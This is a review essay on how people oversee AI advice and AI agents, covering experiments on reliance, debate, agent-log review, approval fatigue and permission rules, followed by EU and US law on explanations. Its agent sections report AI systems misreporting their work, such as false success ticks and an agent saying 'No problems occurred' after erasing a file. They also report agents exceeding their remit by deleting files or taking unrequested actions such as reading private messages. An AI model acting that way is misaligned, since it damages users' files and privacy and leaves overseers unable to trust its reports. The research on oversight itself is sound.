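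When the AI went second, the clinician's answer also sometimes influenced its analysis, even though the AI had instructions to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing the doctor the analysis after they have answered.

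### Second opinions

A second opinion can help a reviewer notice an AI's mistake, but it can also make them doubt good advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help, and some also saw another person's judgement. In two experiments with 944 people in total, a second opinion on every review reduced over-reliance on the AI and increased under-reliance, without significantly changing accuracy. The second opinion too often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. The effects were the same when the researchers attributed the opinion to another AI.

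In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Those who did relied less on wrong advice, without an increase in under-reliance, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. This result is less certain because people chose whether to ask, so Lu and colleagues had to compare those who did with similar people in another group.

An AI system can also appear to provide its own second opinion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when these conclusions agreed and when they differed.

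| | Overall verdict only | Verdict split by source |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agreed: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agreed: wrong advice overruled | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Sources disagreed: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources disagreed: wrong advice overruled | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People took agreement between the two conclusions as confirmation but did not take disagreement as a warning. GPT-5.1 had produced both conclusions, so they could easily share a mistake. In practice, agreement may sometimes indicate that the answer is right, and it would then make sense to follow it more often. The researchers suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability, but they have not yet tested this.

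### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible remedy for a problem the team found in an earlier trial, where physicians who received flawed ChatGPT suggestions scored lower. In the new study, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also received a nudge, a small change to the screen that steers attention without removing any choice. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of its recommendation in each case. The rating, shown as a number with a traffic light, was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

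Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is among the better evidence on how to present AI advice, because the participants were doctors and the researchers assigned the nudge at random. But the nudge combined two parts, so either could be responsible. The traffic light also gave physicians new information, because it showed other models' ratings of the advice. They may have scored higher by following the lights rather than by examining the recommendations more closely. The lights will also help less with mistakes that all the models tend to make.

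### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Unlike a single model listing points for and against its own answer, each debater tries to expose the other's errors. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges who could not read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after language models debated the answers, compared with 60% without help. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people who had read the story, and 74% after hearing from one such person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from only one or two rounds of argument. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after an AI debate than after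 hearing from a single AI adviser. Debate seems most promising when the judge can't see all the evidence. A doctor or loan officer who has the whole file may gain less from it, and would have to read two arguments for every case.

### Comparing the designs

The next table shows how some of these designs changed people's decisions, in percentage points. The figure for right advice under cognitive forcing is an estimate from the published averages and counts wrong decisions rather than rejections.

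| Design and comparison | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, against advice at once | −16 | about +5 | No clear change |
| Evidence for a hidden answer, against a recommendation | −20 | +23 | No clear change |
| Evidence for every answer, against a recommendation | −21 | +7 | Better |
| Second opinion on every case, against none | Fell | Rose | No clear change |
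| Advice split by source, against one verdict | +6 | −5 | No clear change |

Each design that made people accept less wrong advice also made them reject more right advice. As with explanations, the net effect depends on how often the AI errs. It was wrong in a quarter of the questions about meals and half of those about houses. If it were wrong in only 5% of the questions about meals and the effects stayed the same, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points:

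0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.8.

The best design in the house-price experiment would have the same problem. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people with a recommendation would get at least 74% of prices right, because they accepted 82% of its right answers. People with evidence for every price would get at most 73%, even if they were right every time they disagreed with a wrong answer. So when the AI is accurate, it makes more sense to interrupt reviewers only in doubtful cases, as the traffic light is meant to do. A bank might still interrupt them more often if accepting a wrong recommendation costs far more than rejecting a right one.

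The designs also differ in how long they take. A compulsory 30-second wait adds over four hours to a queue of 500 cases. Second opinions on every film review slowed people down, but optional ones did not. Clinicians took about a minute less per case when the AI went first, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was a minute and a half once the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

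At least 95% of clinicians in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so their opinions don't help in choosing between the two orders. Liking a tool also doesn't mean that people will use it as intended. Six of the 43 clinicians who were supposed to answer first did not fully follow the procedure, for example by pasting the case into the AI system without their own answers. This happened in a supervised one-hour session, and a busy doctor would have more reason to skip answering first.

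## Can people review what an AI agent has done?

An AI agent carries out a whole task, for example by searching websites, editing files or running commands, so a reviewer may have hundreds of steps to check rather than the single answer a doctor checks when reviewing a diagnosis. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight becomes harder because agents produce text and actions faster than people can read them, and because some of those actions can't be undone. The reviewer is also usually the user, who is trying to get a job done at the same time.

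Agents also have to make choices the user never mentioned. Suppose someone asks how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent has to decide whether the family lives in Washington State, which day's ticket price to use and what to do if it can't find the price for a child. Each choice can change the answer, and the user may not have thought about any of them.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used this task in the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They also found that people changed their goals along the way. Some added dishes to a takeaway order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they saw the results. A reviewer may therefore have no fixed specification to check the work against.

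### What the reviewer sees

The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. It first shows a plan, which the user can edit. As it works, it adds a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions and regular screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live. The system shows an approval prompt before an irreversible action and includes a summary of the process with its final answer. Other agents add citations, and coding agents can show which lines of code they changed.

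The screenshots and the live browser show what happened, while the action log and summaries are the agent's own account. In the first study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a takeaway order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

### Three studies of a web agent

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. These figures exclude attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and many checked only the final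 result.

The second study tested three shorter displays, again with 12 people. A flowchart showed the main actions as connected boxes. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification display listed the assumptions behind the answer and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and could open the full log at any time.

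| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements, right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Reviewers did best with the specification but took longest to use it. But each display came with different tasks, so the errors may have been easier to find in the tasks shown with the specification. The figures for wrong answers also rest on about two dozen judgements per display.

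People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a sensible plan doesn't show that the agent carried it out correctly. In the recipe task, for example, the agent often reached the right page but didn't scroll down to the appetisers. A flowchart box labelled "look for appetisers" would look the same either way. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

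Participants with the specification also found it hard to follow what the agent had done because the process was left out, and they consulted the full log more often than with the other displays. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant lines of the log and highlighted the evidence on the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the original log. Half the answers were wrong.

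| | Original log | New design | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People recognised errors about 40 seconds faster with the new design, though the difference could be due to chance. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either design. Accuracy rose slightly with the new design because people rejected fewer right answers. People who missed an error were more confident with the new design.

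The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the requirements by hand but relied on the agent's account of whether it had met them, so reviewers saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported success. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The experiment may have understated the value of a better display, because participants could use the browser and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

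### Code that passes its tests

Developers who use coding agents take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it and reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks.

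When reviewing code, people often assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code that passed its tests was correct. They also skimmed the results, and some trusted the agent most when they knew least about the subject. Thorough review took a lot of effort because they hadn't written the code, and because each correction could change other parts of the program that they then had to read again.

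Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how many errors people miss in an agent's code. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The instructions warned that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a fault that those tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

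Most participants checked the code, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, and the faulty code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
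| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check.) The largest drop was between making any check and making a relevant one. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could show which requirements the tests don't cover, but they haven't evaluated this idea.

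Visible failures may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11, but those 11 cases came from six people. Participants also fixed more hidden faults in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice could explain part of this improvement.

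### Approval prompts and attention

When an agent asks permission before each risky action, the user can stop the action, but only if they read the request. Approval fatigue is when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, although they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

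A controlled experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work on code with the agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers approved the command even near the start.

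The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic published the results when it announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Reading every prompt also takes effort, as in the maze experiments. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and each prompt took ten seconds to read properly, a developer would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command. A quarter of interactive sessions in Anthropic's data start with permission prompts switched off.

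Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access to the computer. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they may be less careful than these figures suggest.

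People who switch off approval prompts may still supervise an AI agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier analysis in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Letting users write the rules

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

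One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. A third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
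| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve or reject every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which mostly postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted.

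It is unclear why they approved so much. They saw fewer prompts than people who decided on every action, so the number of prompts can't explain it. People who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so those who did receive prompts may have been more permissive. That could help explain the high approval rate, but not why the group as a whole blocked less. Yan also recruited some participants only for the group that set its own rules, to even out the group sizes, so assignment was not fully random.

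### Showing effects instead of commands

Even an attentive user can't make a good decision if the approval prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

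The agent's later account may not reveal the damage either. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse. People are more likely to publish dramatic accidents, so these figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

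Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, with stronger warnings if it isn't. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes most changes reversible by keeping the agent's changes separate from the user's real files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent has added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can keep or discard the changes. Nobody can undo the leak of a password, so the system still asks permission before the agent reads sensitive files.

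Agents using YoloFS detected and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision, though a hurried user might have accepted them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with the usual setup and interrupted the user less. A list of changed files makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot, but it wouldn't reveal that a billing program ignores refunds, which the user would still have to know to test for.

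## What explanations does the law require?

When a bank uses an AI system to help refuse a loan, the law may require explanations for both the loan officer and the applicant. The officer has to understand the system's output well enough to judge it, and the applicant may have a right to know the reasons and contest them. In the EU, the main duties towards reviewers begin in December 2027, while applicants have had rights under data-protection law since 2018.

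### What the reviewer must be able to understand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, which Annex I covers.

The European Commission's current text of Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could lower its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to give a reason for each score.

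Article 14, from the same European Commission site, concerns the people who oversee the system. The developer must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available;
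- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Neither article prescribes a type of explanation or requires evidence that reviewers decide better with it. Article 14 does have one more concrete rule, that an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. The rule is a procedural safeguard, like the use of a second radiologist to read the highest-risk mammograms in the MASAI trial.

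The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that bought a scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changed it might therefore never have to meet these requirements. Until the requirements apply, organisations have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Since the Omnibus, they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

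### What counts as meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 prohibits such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

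The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. Some scholars, including Sandra Wachter, therefore argued that the right did not exist. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result.

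The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, this information suggested that her credit standing was very good.

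An expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

The CJEU took a different approach. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and understandable way, so that the customer can tell which of her personal data it used. The judges held that neither of the following is enough:

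- a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, on its own;
- a detailed description of every step in the automated decision.

A company can therefore fail in its duty to explain by disclosing too much or too little, and the complexity of its model is no excuse. The ruling probably allows a company to disclose a five-line scorecard, since that is a simple formula.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the dispute.

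The words "actually applied" effectively require the explanation to be faithful. This could rule out some uses of feature attributions. In the earlier loan example, the Shapley values for Model 1 wrongly suggested that the job change made no difference to the refusal. A bank that used them to answer the question the judges suggested would mislead the applicant, whereas rerunning the model would give the right answer.

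Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also held that national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, which Austrian law had done.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

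### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", but adding a reviewer does not always take a decision outside its scope. In 2023, the CJEU ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for other companies. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under this ruling, the score itself counts as the automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

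Records of how reviewers behave could become evidence in such disputes. A loan officer who accepts 96 of 100 recommendations seems to draw on the system more strongly than one who accepts 68, although agreement alone doesn't prove reliance.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. To answer, a bank may need its loan officers to record their own reasons as well as the system's score.

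The right in Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, so a patient can't rely on it if the doctor's system is high-risk only as a medical device. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it may add little in practice to the GDPR. But it could matter most where a reviewer exercises real judgement, because the GDPR right may not apply there.

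It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, and a court may have to decide. The Omnibus did not postpone the article, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The exemption for systems already on the market also refers to the whole regulation, so read literally, it exempts those systems from Article 86 too.

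A 2016 French law sets a more specific rule for public bodies. People can ask how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them. The public body must also disclose the data used and their source, the operations the algorithm carried out, and the parameters it applied to the person's case, with their weights where appropriate. The rule applies even if the algorithm only supported an official's decision, but there are exceptions, such as for national security.

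### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

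According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on these notices, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short. This is much less than the CJEU requires, because the applicant isn't told the direction of the effect or what would have changed the result.

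The commentary suggests two ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The following invented figures show that the choice of average can change the reasons.

| | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
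|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 32 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 28 | 30 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is for time in the job when compared with applicants who just passed (18 points, against 12 for payment history), but for payment history when compared with all applicants (25 points, against 20 for time in the job). Both answers are accurate. On a scorecard, the second calculation gives the same values as SHAP with the average applicant as the baseline, but with the opposite sign.

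An opaque model may not give separate points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to select the reasons. The commentary allows any method with substantially similar results, but similarity is hard to check without points to compare. Different attribution methods can also rank different factors first.

When a reviewer is involved, the reasons must come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses the loan, the notice must draw on both the score and the officer's review.

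In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if a "black-box" model makes those reasons hard to identify. In its announcement of Circular 2023-03, the CFPB added that lenders can't just tick reasons on a sample form if these don't accurately explain the refusal. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

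The circulars were among 67 documents the CFPB withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents in its notice. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies without the circulars.

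National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the CFPB restated the duty in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". The number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the article may contain a mix-up, and lenders should check the CFPB's own text before relying on it.

Regulation B changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to refusal notices. One removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it looked neutral. Applicants still receive reasons for a refusal, but they have probably lost one way to use those reasons against the lender.

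### Should explanations be compulsory?

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act rest on assumptions that experiments support only weakly. One is that tools for interpreting an output help reviewers use it well, although on average explanations have improved decisions very little. Another is that people who know about automation bias can resist it. But the programmers who checked an AI agent's code left most of its hidden faults unfixed, despite a warning about the limits of the supplied tests. (Without the warning, they might have missed more.)

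Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The physicians who used CORA lost more right answers to under-reliance than to over-reliance, so safeguards aimed only at over-reliance could make an accurate system less useful.

The main argument against a blanket duty to explain is that explanations can make decisions worse. The medical students choosing drugs did worse with explanations when the AI was wrong, which suggests showing explanations selectively. The AI Act leaves room for this, because developers have to provide interpretation tools only as appropriate and proportionate. But a cautious company may add a heat map to every output, since this is easier than proving that its reviewers do better without one.

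Other critics have suggested different safeguards. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes Ben Green's 2022 proposal for institutional oversight. Organisations would have to justify an AI system, evaluate it and get democratic approval for it, instead of relying on individual reviewers to catch its errors. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm mostly want action rather than an explanation, and that outside audits might serve them better.

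The usual argument for requiring explanations is that they let people contest decisions and hold organisations to account, even if they don't make reviewers more accurate. The CJEU reasoned that the right to contest an automated decision can't fully serve its purpose unless people understand the reasons for the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry adds in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

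This is a strong argument for explaining decisions to the people they affect. A counterfactual that reveals a bad reason may not help a loan officer predict whether the applicant will repay, but it gives the applicant good grounds to object. The applicant also receives it after the decision, too late for it to mislead the officer. A bank could therefore give every refused applicant a counterfactual without showing it to the loan officer.

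The argument is a weaker justification for showing explanations to reviewers. It also depends on the explanation being faithful, since an applicant who receives the wrong reasons will contest the wrong thing. If the applicant complains, the person who reconsiders the case may find the system's explanation as persuasive as the first reviewer might have. Complaints also reveal only some of the system's errors, because people rarely contest a loan they should not have received.
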